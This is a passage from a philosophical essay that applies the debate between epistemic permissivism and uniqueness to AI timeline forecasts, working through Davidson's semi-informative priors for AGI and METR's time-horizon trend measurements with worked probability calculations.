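Schoenfield had anticipated cases like the gumballs, and she grants that a person can be ignorant of the right credence if they accept a principle that would determine it. A poker player may not know how likely a straight is, but she knows that she should treat every possible hand as equally likely and count the straights. Schoenfield doubts that anyone accepts principles detailed enough to produce a single credence about rain in Honolulu, even with unlimited time to work it out. Horowitz and Dogramaci are more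 hopeful, because philosophers took a long time to discover the principles we have now, such as matching our credences to known chances, and may discover more.

That answer expresses a hope without arguing for it. Horowitz and Dogramaci also concede that uniqueness would fail if "rational" meant only what Schoenfield proposes. In their own usage, calling a credence rational means planning to have it on that evidence and recommending it to others. They won't recommend both 0.4 and 0.6, so when they can't choose, they recommend nothing. This explains why a defender of uniqueness might not recommend a credence about rain in Honolulu, but it doesn't show that there is a right one.

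### Sharpening to 0.6

Horowitz and Dogramaci also argue that Schoenfield's position is unstable. Suppose someone has an imprecise credence from 0.4 to 0.7 and regards every number in that range as rational. She expects 0.6 to be no less accurate than her present attitude, so she may adopt it on a whim. Once she does, she expects 0.6 to be more accurate than any other credence, which makes it the only rational one in Schoenfield's sense. She has gone from permissivism to uniqueness about the case without any new evidence.

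A permissivist can say this doesn't matter. Someone who learns to like broccoli will stop calling it disgusting, which is fine if "disgusting" expresses her tastes. Horowitz and Dogramaci anticipate this reply and object that judgements of rationality are less useful if they can change on a whim. They imagine a permissivist who trains a disciple and gives him a gold star for every credence within her range. Years later he returns with an opinion about extraterrestrial life, but he has forgotten nearly all his evidence. By then she has adopted precise credences on such matters, and they may differ from the ones she once rewarded, so she can't take his word even though he used only methods she approved.

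Schoenfield replies that a defender of uniqueness could end up in the same position. He doesn't think his imprecise credence is rational either, so he has no more reason than a permissivist does to keep it, and he may also drift to a precise one. She adds that a permissivist can evaluate credences just as carefully, by saying "rationally required" where he says "rational" and "permitted but not required" where he says nothing. His own standard also looks too severe. If only precise credences are rational, he must judge almost all of people's opinions irrational, except those about coins, lotteries and the weather forecasts on their phones. Horowitz and Dogramaci readily accept this, and don't expect people to be rational very often.

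By the end, the three agree that permissivists and defenders of uniqueness will mostly reach the same opinions about rain and act the same way. Schoenfield thinks the remaining dispute is mostly about how to use the word "rational". She illustrates this with a woman in Seattle whose credence in some claim ranges from 0.4 to 0.7. Moving to Massachusetts would make the woman more confident because of the cold, and moving to Texas would make her less confident because of the heat, but her confidence would stay within that range. Schoenfield sees no reason for the woman to worry about either move, since she doesn't expect it to make her less accurate.

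With a precise credence of 35%, Mira expected both Ruth's number and Paul's to be less accurate than her own, so she had a reason to worry that taking the job at Paul's institute would make her drift to 50%. If her credence had been imprecise, from 20% to 50%, Schoenfield would tell her to take the job. The drift may not harm her accuracy, but what happens to the ministry's plan would depend on its direction. She could prevent this by giving the ministry her original range and warning that any single number she reports depends partly on where she happens to work.

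Schoenfield's argument supports permissivism only for people who are undecided between credences, but Ruth and Paul, as first described, had precise credences of 20% and 50%. Ruth expects 50% to be less accurate than her own credence. If "rational" means what Schoenfield suggests in the dialogue, Ruth should call Paul's credence irrational, and he should say the same of hers.

However, Ruth and Paul may really be undecided. Perhaps both have the imprecise credence from 0.2 to 0.5, and each picked one end of it because a colleague had asked for a number. We could test this by offering them the $100 ticket on the milestone at $35. If their credences were precise, one would be keen to buy it and the other to sell it. If both hesitate, and still hesitate at $34 or $36, they probably never disagreed about the milestone.

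## Davidson's prior for AGI: one record, several starting probabilities

Ruth and Paul have read so much about AI that it is hard to find where their probabilities separate, so a forecast based on very little evidence is easier to inspect. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun at Dartmouth. Once a year she hears how much work researchers have put into AI, and that AGI still hasn't arrived. Davidson asks how likely she should think AGI is to arrive by a given date.

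AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In 2021, Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. Those figures are now out of date. He made them without evidence about what AI systems could do, as a starting point for people who would add that evidence themselves. But his method is a good test for uniqueness, because the evidence can be stated in one sentence and people can still get very different probabilities from it.

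### From the first year to the next ten

Suppose each year of research has the same chance of producing AGI, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each failed year is then evidence that the chance is low. Let the probability of success in the first year be 1/V, so V is 100 if that probability is 1%. In the version of the rule Davidson mostly uses, each failure adds one to the denominator, so after n failed years the probability of success in the next year is 1/(V + n).

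To find the chance of no success in the next m years, we multiply the chances of failure for each:

(V + n − 1)/(V + n) × (V + n)/(V + n + 1) × … × (V + n + m − 2)/(V + n + m − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves:

chance of no success = (V + n − 1)/(V + n + m − 1)

From 1956 to 2026 there were 70 failed years. With V = 100, the chance of ten more failed years is 169/179, or 94.4%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.6%. The table gives the result for other starting points. Its third column shows when AGI would have had a 50% chance, as estimated in 1956, of having arrived. The last column counts research instead of years, as explained below.

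| First-year probability | V | Even odds by | AGI by 2036, counting years | AGI by 2036, counting research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1957 | 12% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 100 | 2055 | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| 1/300 | 300 | 2255 | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 2955 | 0.9% | 2.1% |

The first row uses the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. The other three use Davidson's central value of 1/300 for the first-year probability and the two ends of his preferred range.

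Someone who began with V = 100 and has seen 70 failures is in the same position as someone who began with V = 170 and has seen none. V therefore has the same effect as failures already observed. The last row of the table starts with 900 more of these than the second row, and the real record adds only 70 to each. This is why Davidson denies that the failure to build AGI so far is a strong reason to think it is far away. Anyone who gets a very low probability from this method must have expected, before anybody had tried, that AGI would take centuries.

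Besides V, a person has to choose how firmly to hold her first opinion about the yearly chance, which Davidson represents by a number of "virtual successes". The formula above assumes one. If V is 100, a hundred failures then halve the yearly probability, to 1/200. With ten virtual successes they lower it only to 1/110, and with a tenth of one they lower it to 1/1,100. She also has to decide when attempts to build AGI began. If they began in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, she has seen only 26 failures, and with V = 100 her probability of AGI by 2036 is 7.4%.

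### Counting research or computing power

We seem to learn less from a year in which ten people work on a problem than from one in which ten thousand do. Davidson therefore tries counting each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one attempt. American research as a whole grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and he estimates that AI research has been growing by about 11%. At those rates, one year of AI research contains as many attempts as two and a half years in a typical field. The 70 years since 1956 count as about 174 ordinary years, and the next ten as about 25. With V = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 25/(300 + 174 + 24), or 5.0%, nearly twice the figure for calendar years.

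The extra failures lower the probability, but the extra future attempts raise it by more, unless V was already very small. Under Laplace's rule, the two effects almost cancel.

Davidson's third count treats each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop a single system as one attempt. The price of computing power had fallen by a factor of about a hundred billion since 1956, and he expected it to fall by another factor of a hundred by 2036 while budgets grew, which would allow many more attempts. His central estimates in 2021 were 4% counting years, 8% counting research and 15% counting computing power, though part of the rise from 8% to 15% came from giving half the weight to a late starting date. He combined the three using weights he set by intuition.

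A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the method, objects that there is no clear-cut "first trial" of building AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability, and calls the resulting prior useless. Davidson's defence is that nobody has to believe in separate trials, because the formula also describes a spread of opinion about how much total effort AGI will take, and we can ask directly whether that spread is reasonable. This is a fair answer to the objection about trials, but it doesn't tell us which spread to have.

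### Can ignorance supply the number?

If the person in isolation knows nothing, perhaps her ignorance determines where she should start. According to the principle of indifference, we should give equal probability to possibilities that we have no reason to distinguish. Duersch and Catanach (2019), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, use its older name, the principle of insufficient reason, and describe it as a ban on breaking symmetries of belief without justification. Laplace's rule applies the principle by treating every value of the yearly chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average of those values is one half, so V is 2.

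Laplace's rule gives absurd results for AGI. In 1956, it would have justified a 91% probability of success within ten years if we count in years, 83% if we count in two-year periods, and 99% if we count in months. Yet the choice of period is not evidence about AI. All three ways of counting now give about 12% for the ten years to 2036, but only because so much time has passed that, on Laplace's rule, AGI should almost certainly have arrived already.

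Bas van Fraassen's cube factory shows that the problem is general. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we know nothing else about them. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of 1 cm or less is 1/2. But a cube with a 1 cm side has a face area of 1 square centimetre, out of a possible 4, and a volume of 1 cubic centimetre, out of a possible 8. The probability is therefore 1/4 if all areas are equally likely, and 1/8 if all volumes are. We are equally ignorant of all three quantities, so we have no reason to be indifferent about one of them and not the others.

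Timelines have the same problem. Suppose we know only that the yearly chance of AGI is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, so the average wait is between 10 and 1,000 years. If we spread our credence evenly over the average wait, the probability that it is less than a century is 9%, but if we spread it evenly over the yearly chance, that probability is 91%.

Objective Bayesians have proposed several repairs. One is to treat ranges as equally likely if their endpoints have the same ratio, so that a wait of 10 to 100 years is as probable as one of 100 to 1,000. The answer is then 50% whether we think in waits or in yearly chances. But this answer depends on the limits we began with. If the longest possible wait is 10,000 years, it drops to a third, and without limits the method gives no probabilities.

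Harold Jeffreys found a general recipe for priors that don't depend on how we describe the unknown quantity. Applied to a yearly chance of success, it again gives a first-year probability of one half, but with half a virtual success instead of one. After 70 failures, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 6%, half of what Laplace's rule gives, even though both priors are meant to express ignorance. The recipe gives a different prior if we describe the research as trying until the first success, which is presumably how AGI research will go. That prior gives no usable probability until a success has occurred, so it can't be used to forecast the first AGI.

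E. T. Jaynes recommended the distribution with maximum entropy, meaning the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know. If we know only that the average wait for AGI is 100 years, this distribution gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving each year, provided it hasn't arrived already. The chance over any ten years is 9.6%, whether we start in 1956, in 2026 or after ten thousand years of failure. The person in isolation would therefore learn nothing from the years of failure, which are her only evidence. She also hasn't been told the average wait that the calculation assumes.

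*Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief* also lists axioms from Shore and Johnson that support Jaynes's method. The first, called "uniqueness", requires only that updating a belief on new observations should have a single result. Two people with different starting points can both accept this axiom.

Rudolf Carnap hoped to derive starting probabilities from logic. In one of his systems, the starting probability of a claim is its "logical width", the fraction of possibilities in which it is true. Davidson points out that this system is mathematically equivalent to his own formula, with logical width in place of the first-trial probability. But to apply it to AGI, we would need to know the fraction of years of trying in which AGI gets built, which is roughly what we wanted to find out.

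Davidson concluded that he should put less trust in priors that appeal to simplicity, symmetry or entropy. A defender of uniqueness can agree, because there might be one correct prior even if no simple rule identifies it. But such rules were the most promising explanation of what would make that prior correct.

### Asking other technologies

Davidson takes his own starting probabilities from history. He lists 11 cases of a scientific field achieving an ambitious goal, with a median time of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so his estimates from this class range from a cautious 1/300 to an optimistic 1/50. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in a given year. Inventions that transform work and society are so rare that he puts AGI's yearly chance below 1/130. He also considers other transformative technologies that researchers are now trying to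 build, because giving each a generous probability implies an implausible number of revolutions by next decade.

He calls all these arguments fairly weak and says one could reasonably differ from his numbers by at least a factor of three in either direction. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) likewise stresses that the method depends heavily on the first-trial probability and that the choice of comparisons is subjective.

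Davidson's factor of three sounds like permissivism, and the range it covers, from 1% to 5.6% by 2036, is wide enough to matter. But "reasonably" may mean only that a sensible person could get the probability wrong, and Ross, who defends uniqueness only for ideally rational people, could accept that. The person in isolation also learned nothing about mathematical conjectures or the history of flight after 1956. Two people who weigh those comparisons differently may know different things about mathematics and flight, in which case their disagreement does not test uniqueness.

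Readers of the report disagreed. One commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, was still tempted by Laplace's rule. Davidson agreed that researchers' optimism before Dartmouth was some reason for a high first-year probability, though not for one as high as 50%. He also admitted that his range might be too low, because he chose it knowing that AGI hadn't arrived. If that knowledge lowered his starting probability, and he then lowered it again for 70 years of failure, he counted the same evidence twice. Every AI forecaster runs this risk, because they all have to choose a prior after seeing the evidence.

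The record provides some evidence about which prior to use. On Laplace's rule, the chance of 70 straight failures was 1 in 71. With V = 100 it was 59%, and with V = 1,000 it was 93%. So someone who started with equal credence in Laplace's rule and V = 100 should now favour V = 100 by about 42 to 1, but the record favours V = 1,000 over V = 100 by only 1.6 to 1.

As Davidson points out, this has the odd consequence that a person who is less optimistic about AGI at the start can end up expecting it sooner. Suppose she starts with a 20% credence that AGI is impossible and uses Laplace's rule for the rest. After 70 failures, she is 95% confident that AGI is impossible and gives it a 0.7% chance of arriving by 2036. If she had used V = 100 instead, she would be only 30% confident that it is impossible and would give it a 3.9% chance by 2036.

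Subjective Bayesians think that the search for a correct prior is a mistake. On the strictest version of their view, a rational person's credences need only be coherent and follow Bayes' rule. This view has trouble with someone who has always been certain that AGI would arrive in 2027. His credences are coherent, and he predicted all 70 failures with complete confidence, so by the test of the last two paragraphs he has done better than Laplace, Davidson or anyone else in the table. To call him unreasonable, we need a rule that goes beyond coherence and doesn't come from the record. Davidson uses such a rule when he says it would be unreasonable to think AGI ten times as likely to arrive in the 2050s as in the 2060s. This is plausible for someone who knows only what the person in isolation knows. But it excludes sudden peaks and allows both V = 100 and V = 1,000, so it supports moderate permissivism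 at least as well as it supports uniqueness.

### How long until the priors agree?

Subjective Bayesians often reply that the starting point doesn't matter much, because evidence will bring people together. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved one of the best-known theorems to this effect in 1962. Suppose two people apply Bayes' rule to the same endless stream of evidence, and neither gives probability zero to anything the other thinks possible. Then each should be certain that their probabilities for what comes next will eventually become as close as anyone likes.

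The conditions exclude some forecasters. No number of impressive systems short of AGI itself will change the mind of a person who is certain that AGI is impossible. An earlier theorem of Leonard Savage's also requires the two people to agree on how probable each observation would be under each hypothesis, and forecasters who read the same test results differently don't. The certainty in the theorem is also each person's own, so it doesn't guarantee from the outside that they will agree on the truth.

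Above all, the theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes. The person with V = 100 now thinks AGI by 2036 is six times as likely as the person with V = 1,000 does. If failure is the only evidence, their probabilities for the next ten years will come within a factor of two of each other after 791 failed years, in 2747. Two people who disagree about a coin can watch a thousand tosses in an afternoon and see both heads and tails, but people who disagree about AGI get only one observation a year, and each one is a failure until AGI arrives and settles the question.

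Evidence about AI systems themselves could change these probabilities much faster. Suppose everyone agrees that new results are 50 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as they are otherwise. Laplace's 12% rises to 88%, and the 0.9% of someone with V = 1,000 rises to 32%. The gap between them grows from 11 percentage points to 56, although their odds still differ by a factor of 15. The same factor produces a smaller gap when both probabilities are close to 0% or both are close to 100%. With a Bayes factor of 1,000 instead of 50, they would be at 99% and 90%.

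So priors matter most when the evidence is neither weak nor overwhelming. Suppose the ministry applies its 30% threshold to AGI by 2036. Without further evidence, none of the priors in the table would justify funding the emergency plan. With evidence that has a Bayes factor of 50, all of them would. If the factor is between about 3 and 46, the decision depends on which prior the ministry uses. If we leave out Laplace's rule because the record discredits it, the range is still 7 to 46.

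A Bayes factor of 50 is also large for one batch of news. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) reports a large change in its author's probability for a different milestone, the full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028. The probability rose from around 15% to a bit below 30%, which implies a Bayes factor of a little over 2. It would take almost five independent updates of that size to make a factor of 50. The author also describes these guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable", so the exact figure shouldn't be given much weight.

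### Do timeline disputes come down to priors?

People who argue about AI timelines sometimes decide that their points about chips and test results didn't matter, because they disagreed only in that one of them started with a strong prior against rapid change. Davidson's formula shows how this could happen. Two people can agree on every fact in the record and on what each fact implies, and still differ by a factor of six.

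Davidson's later work suggests that the prior isn't the whole story. A participant in the forum discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls three Open Philanthropy reports on timelines. One compared AI training with biological brains and had a median about 30 years away. As the participant remembers it, Davidson's priors pointed to a significantly later date, and his subsequent model of how growing computing power would automate work pointed to a significantly earlier one. For that model, Davidson used the evidence that the person in isolation wasn't allowed to see. He hadn't found a better prior for her.

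There is much more of that evidence now. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode recorded in July 2026, Wiblin goes through seven pieces of it, including the revenue of AI companies, the length of the programming tasks that AI systems complete, a breakthrough in mathematics and the poor results of AI systems that try to run a shop. He thinks four unresolved questions still divide the forecasters who expect AGI soon from those who don't. One is how far success at cleanly specified work, such as programming, carries over to messy work with people, suppliers and paperwork. AI companies can check programs automatically and train their systems on the results, so progress in programming may be a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

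Two forecasters who disagree about this will use different Bayes factors even if they share a prior. Suppose both start at 5.6%. One thinks the programming results are 8 times as likely if AGI is near, and the other thinks they are only twice as likely, because programming is a special case. The first is now at 32% and the second at 11%. More evidence about programming won't bring their estimates closer, but evidence about shops might.

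One could also call this a difference in priors, since a hypothetical prior in Titelbaum and Kopec's sense includes a person's views about programming and shops. All disagreement between coherent people with the same evidence comes down to priors in this sense, because "prior" covers everything except the evidence, but they may still have things to argue about.

Even a prior in the narrow sense doesn't justify ignoring arguments. A person may be right to doubt a clever case for short timelines before she can say what is wrong with it, just as most people rightly doubt a clever proof that 1 equals 2. From the outside, this doubt looks the same as stubbornness. But a prior of V = 1,000 commits her to 32% after evidence with a Bayes factor of 50, so if she accepts both the evidence and that factor but stays at 1%, her prior can't be the reason.

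## METR's time-horizon measurements: one data set, several dates

The person in isolation learned only that AGI hadn't arrived. Forecasters today can also see how quickly AI systems are improving, and many rely on a chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The chart shows how long a software task each new model can complete. METR publishes its results and analysis code, so two forecasters can start from the same data, but they can still get dates that are years apart.

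### From pass rates to a horizon

METR introduced its time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its suite now has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which would take a skilled person from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt many of them and averages the times of the successful attempts. It estimates the times for the rest, including 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. An earlier critique, Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too few people.

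Each model attempts each task several times and passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results. In the notation of METR (2026), which examines the method's assumptions, it amounts to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and METR fits *h* and β separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. With a larger β, the chance of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes.

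A two-hour horizon means that a model is predicted to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do, and their chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizons have grown very quickly. METR gives 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 of 2023, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. It added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Since then, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that task suite, which contains no task longer than 30 hours.

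METR has added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

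### Three doubling times from one table

METR (2026) published horizons for 14 models in January and fitted trends from three starting years. The table extends each trend from a horizon of 16 hours to one of 2,000 hours, a working year. This is an increase by a factor of 125, or just under seven doublings.

| Models released since | Doubling time | METR's confidence interval | Years from 16 to 2,000 hours | Date, counting from April 2026 |
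|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | none given | 3.7 | End of 2029 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 107 to 161 days | 2.5 | Autumn 2028 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | none given | 1.7 | End of 2027 |

Mistakes about the growth rate affect the date much more than mistakes about today's horizon. METR's intervals for individual models often extend a factor of two in each direction, but that is one doubling, which changes the date by three to six and a half months. Other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, which would delay the date by four months at most. The choice of starting year for estimating the growth rate changes the date by two years.

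The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's older suite and 131 days with the new one. The two suites cover mostly the same models, so newer, better AI doesn't explain the difference. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Switching to the new suite brings forward the date of a working-year horizon by about eight months. METR thinks the new suite is better, but it had no strict rule for choosing the tasks.

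The data rule out some ways of extending the trend. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves for models up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the others. A forecaster who expects horizons to grow by the same number of minutes each year is therefore ignoring the evidence. It is harder to rule out growth that is exponential now but will level off. METR sees no sign of slowing, but points out that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

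### How long is long enough?

Nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder, let alone AGI. The next table gives the years needed to go from a 16-hour horizon to each of four possible thresholds.

| Horizon required | Trend since 2019 | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
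| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 5.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Forty working years (80,000 hours) | 6.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

Even the slowest trend reaches forty working years before the end of 2032. So Ruth can't get her 20% for 2035 just by choosing a slow trend and a demanding threshold. She has to doubt that the trend will last, or that a long horizon on METR's tasks would be enough for the milestone.

She might also require more than 50% success. At 80%, METR's chart shows about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, two doublings short of 16 hours. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so reaching an 80% horizon of one working year would take 4.8, 3.2 or 2.2 years on the three trends.

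METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, and one of its experiments shows how unreliable the figure would be. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now be steeper. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. If we extend the curves to 99%, a 50% horizon of 12 hours with a slope (β) of 0.6 gives about 20 seconds, while 9 hours with a β of 0.95, roughly what the changed results imply, gives about four minutes. A few odd failures on very short tasks can therefore change the 99% horizon by a factor of twelve.

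METR tested rival curves by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model did best, but several others did almost as well. The evidence therefore helps to choose the curve, but it doesn't determine how reliable an automated coder has to be, because that is part of what Ruth and Paul mean by the term. They need to agree on the required reliability before they compare probabilities.

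### Nine minutes at Google

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most people's jobs. In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that this makes the chart a very poor guide to real work. He used data that Google and OpenAI had published about their researchers' use of AI. At 80% success, he put the horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates derived from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

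A gap of that size is a little over five doublings. If it stayed constant, it would delay a given horizon by nearly three years on the slowest trend and by a little over one year on the fastest. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is therefore more important. He bases this on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

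OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check. From March to October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, drawing METR's curve through both points for each month gives a 50% horizon that rises from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, a rate that would double it about every 19 months. Two points can't fix a curve precisely, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks in either group. But Naam could be right about slow growth at 80% even if growth at 50% is close to METR's slower trends.

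OpenAI's success rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI warns staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If staff now delegate harder work, the figures understate the improvement.

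Other evidence supports Naam's general point. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks at the research institute Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

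Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had extrapolated METR's trend to very short timelines. METR could accept much of this, since it has never claimed that its horizons apply to whole jobs. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

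### Fit, simplicity and recency

Suppose Ruth extends the trend since 2019 and Paul the trend since 2024. Ruth's trend covers more years and describes them with a single growth rate. Paul thinks companies now train models so differently that GPT-2 is no guide to what comes next. A permissivist can say that both are reasonable. Thomas Kuhn argued in the 1970s that scientists who all want theories to be accurate, simple and broad in scope may still choose different ones because they weigh these virtues differently. In "Evidence Can Be Permissive" (2013), Thomas Kelly similarly argued that someone who cares more about gaining true beliefs than avoiding false ones may believe a claim on evidence that leaves a more cautious person undecided.

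Statisticians have more than one rule for trading fit against simplicity. Hirotugu Akaike's rule and Gideon Schwarz's both start from the log-likelihood, which is higher the more probable a statistical model makes the data, and subtract a penalty for each number estimated from the data. Akaike's penalty is 1, while Schwarz's depends on the amount of data and is about 1.3 for 14 AI models. A trend that speeds up needs two more numbers than a steady one, a date for the change and a second growth rate. If these raise the log-likelihood by 2.3, Akaike's rule favours the change, because the extra penalty is 2, and Schwarz's favours steady growth, because the extra penalty is 2.6.

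A defender of uniqueness can reply that the rules have different purposes. Akaike's is meant to find the model that will predict best, while Schwarz's approximates a comparison of how probable the models are, so someone who wants a credence should use probabilities. This is a good reply to the example, but Schwarz's rule leaves out the models' prior probabilities, which Ruth and Paul may also disagree about.

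Titelbaum and Kopec, in *Plausible Permissivism*, give separate reasons for doubting that evidence alone settles such matters. Kopec thinks rational attitudes are those that best serve a person's epistemic goals, which may differ between people. Titelbaum uses the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first observed before 2030, or blue and not observed until later. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue, so we need some further reason to expect emeralds first seen after 2030 to be green. Similarly, METR's data fit "horizons double every 131 days" exactly as well as "horizons double every 131 days until 2027 and every 400 days after that". Titelbaum argues that we can't learn from experience which descriptions to extend into the future, because experience supports predictions only once we prefer some descriptions to others. A defender of uniqueness then has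 to say that we can know by reflection which descriptions to extend, or that we can't tell what our evidence supports.

Titelbaum and Kopec also describe a "Reasoning Room", where people with the same evidence use different but equally reliable methods. If each method answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, it seems reasonable for each person to trust their own. But when two people disagree, exactly one is right, and because their methods are equally reliable, each has a 50% chance of being right. Anyone who knows both answers should have a credence of 50%. Ruth and Paul know both answers from the start, since either can calculate the other's trend in a minute. They also have no record of how often forecasts over seven doublings come true, so they can't claim that their methods are equally reliable.

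### Mixing the three fits

A defender of uniqueness can tell Ruth and Paul to weight each trend by its probability and average the results, as Mira did with her two explanations for AI's slow effect on the economy.

Suppose the question is whether any model will have a working-year horizon by the end of 2028. The three trends imply waits of 3.7, 2.5 and 1.7 years. If there is an 80% chance that the true wait is within a factor of 1.5 of the trend's figure, and its logarithm follows a bell curve, the chances of meeting that deadline are 16%, 62% and 94% respectively. The weights below are invented.

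| | Weight of trend since 2019 | Weight of trend since 2023 | Weight of trend since 2024 | Chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 57% |
| Ruth | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 27% |
| Paul | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 69% |

Mixing the trends gives each person one answer, but two people get the same answer only if they use the same weights. Even equal weights, which look neutral, give a result that depends on which trends are included, and it would change if METR also fit a fourth trend since 2025. Averaging Ruth's weights with Paul's gives 48%, but this treats the two as equally likely to be right, and someone has to justify that weighting too.

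We can use Bayes' rule to adjust the weights as evidence arrives. To do so, we have to treat the three trends as predictions that horizons will keep doubling every 197, 131 or 89 days. We can't just compare how well they fit the January table, because the trend since 2024 doesn't cover earlier models. November's reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, counts against the slowest prediction. If such a result is 20 times as likely on either of the faster predictions as on the slowest, Ruth's chance rises from 27% to 61% and Paul's from 69% to 81%, narrowing the gap between them from 42 percentage points to 20. A factor of 20 may be too large, since the new estimate comes from a different suite and probably includes many of the same models, but the example shows how further measurements could bring Ruth and Paul closer together.

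Past measurements can't do the same for a fourth possibility, that growth has continued until now but will level off before the time horizon reaches a working year. If this gets a weight of 25% and the three trends share the rest equally, the chance by the end of 2028 falls from 57% to 43%. With a weight of 50%, it falls to 29%. The past results are equally likely under a slowdown that hasn't begun and under the trend it departs from, so the Bayes factor is 1 and METR's data don't change the relative weights of the two. Any evidence about such a slowdown has to come from elsewhere, such as the cost of chips or the limits of training methods.

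Titelbaum and Kopec quote Patrick Suppes on a man who has bought grapes at the same shop fifteen times and never found a rotten one. Suppes would call the man unreasonable if he gave rotten grapes a probability of 2/3 next time, though Suppes was "not prepared to say what I think is optimal". Ruth's weight of 0.8 on the slowest trend may soon be as hard to defend as the man's 2/3. But if she moves most of that weight to a slowdown that begins next year, Paul can't use METR's existing measurements to argue against her.

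## Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026: did they have the same evidence?

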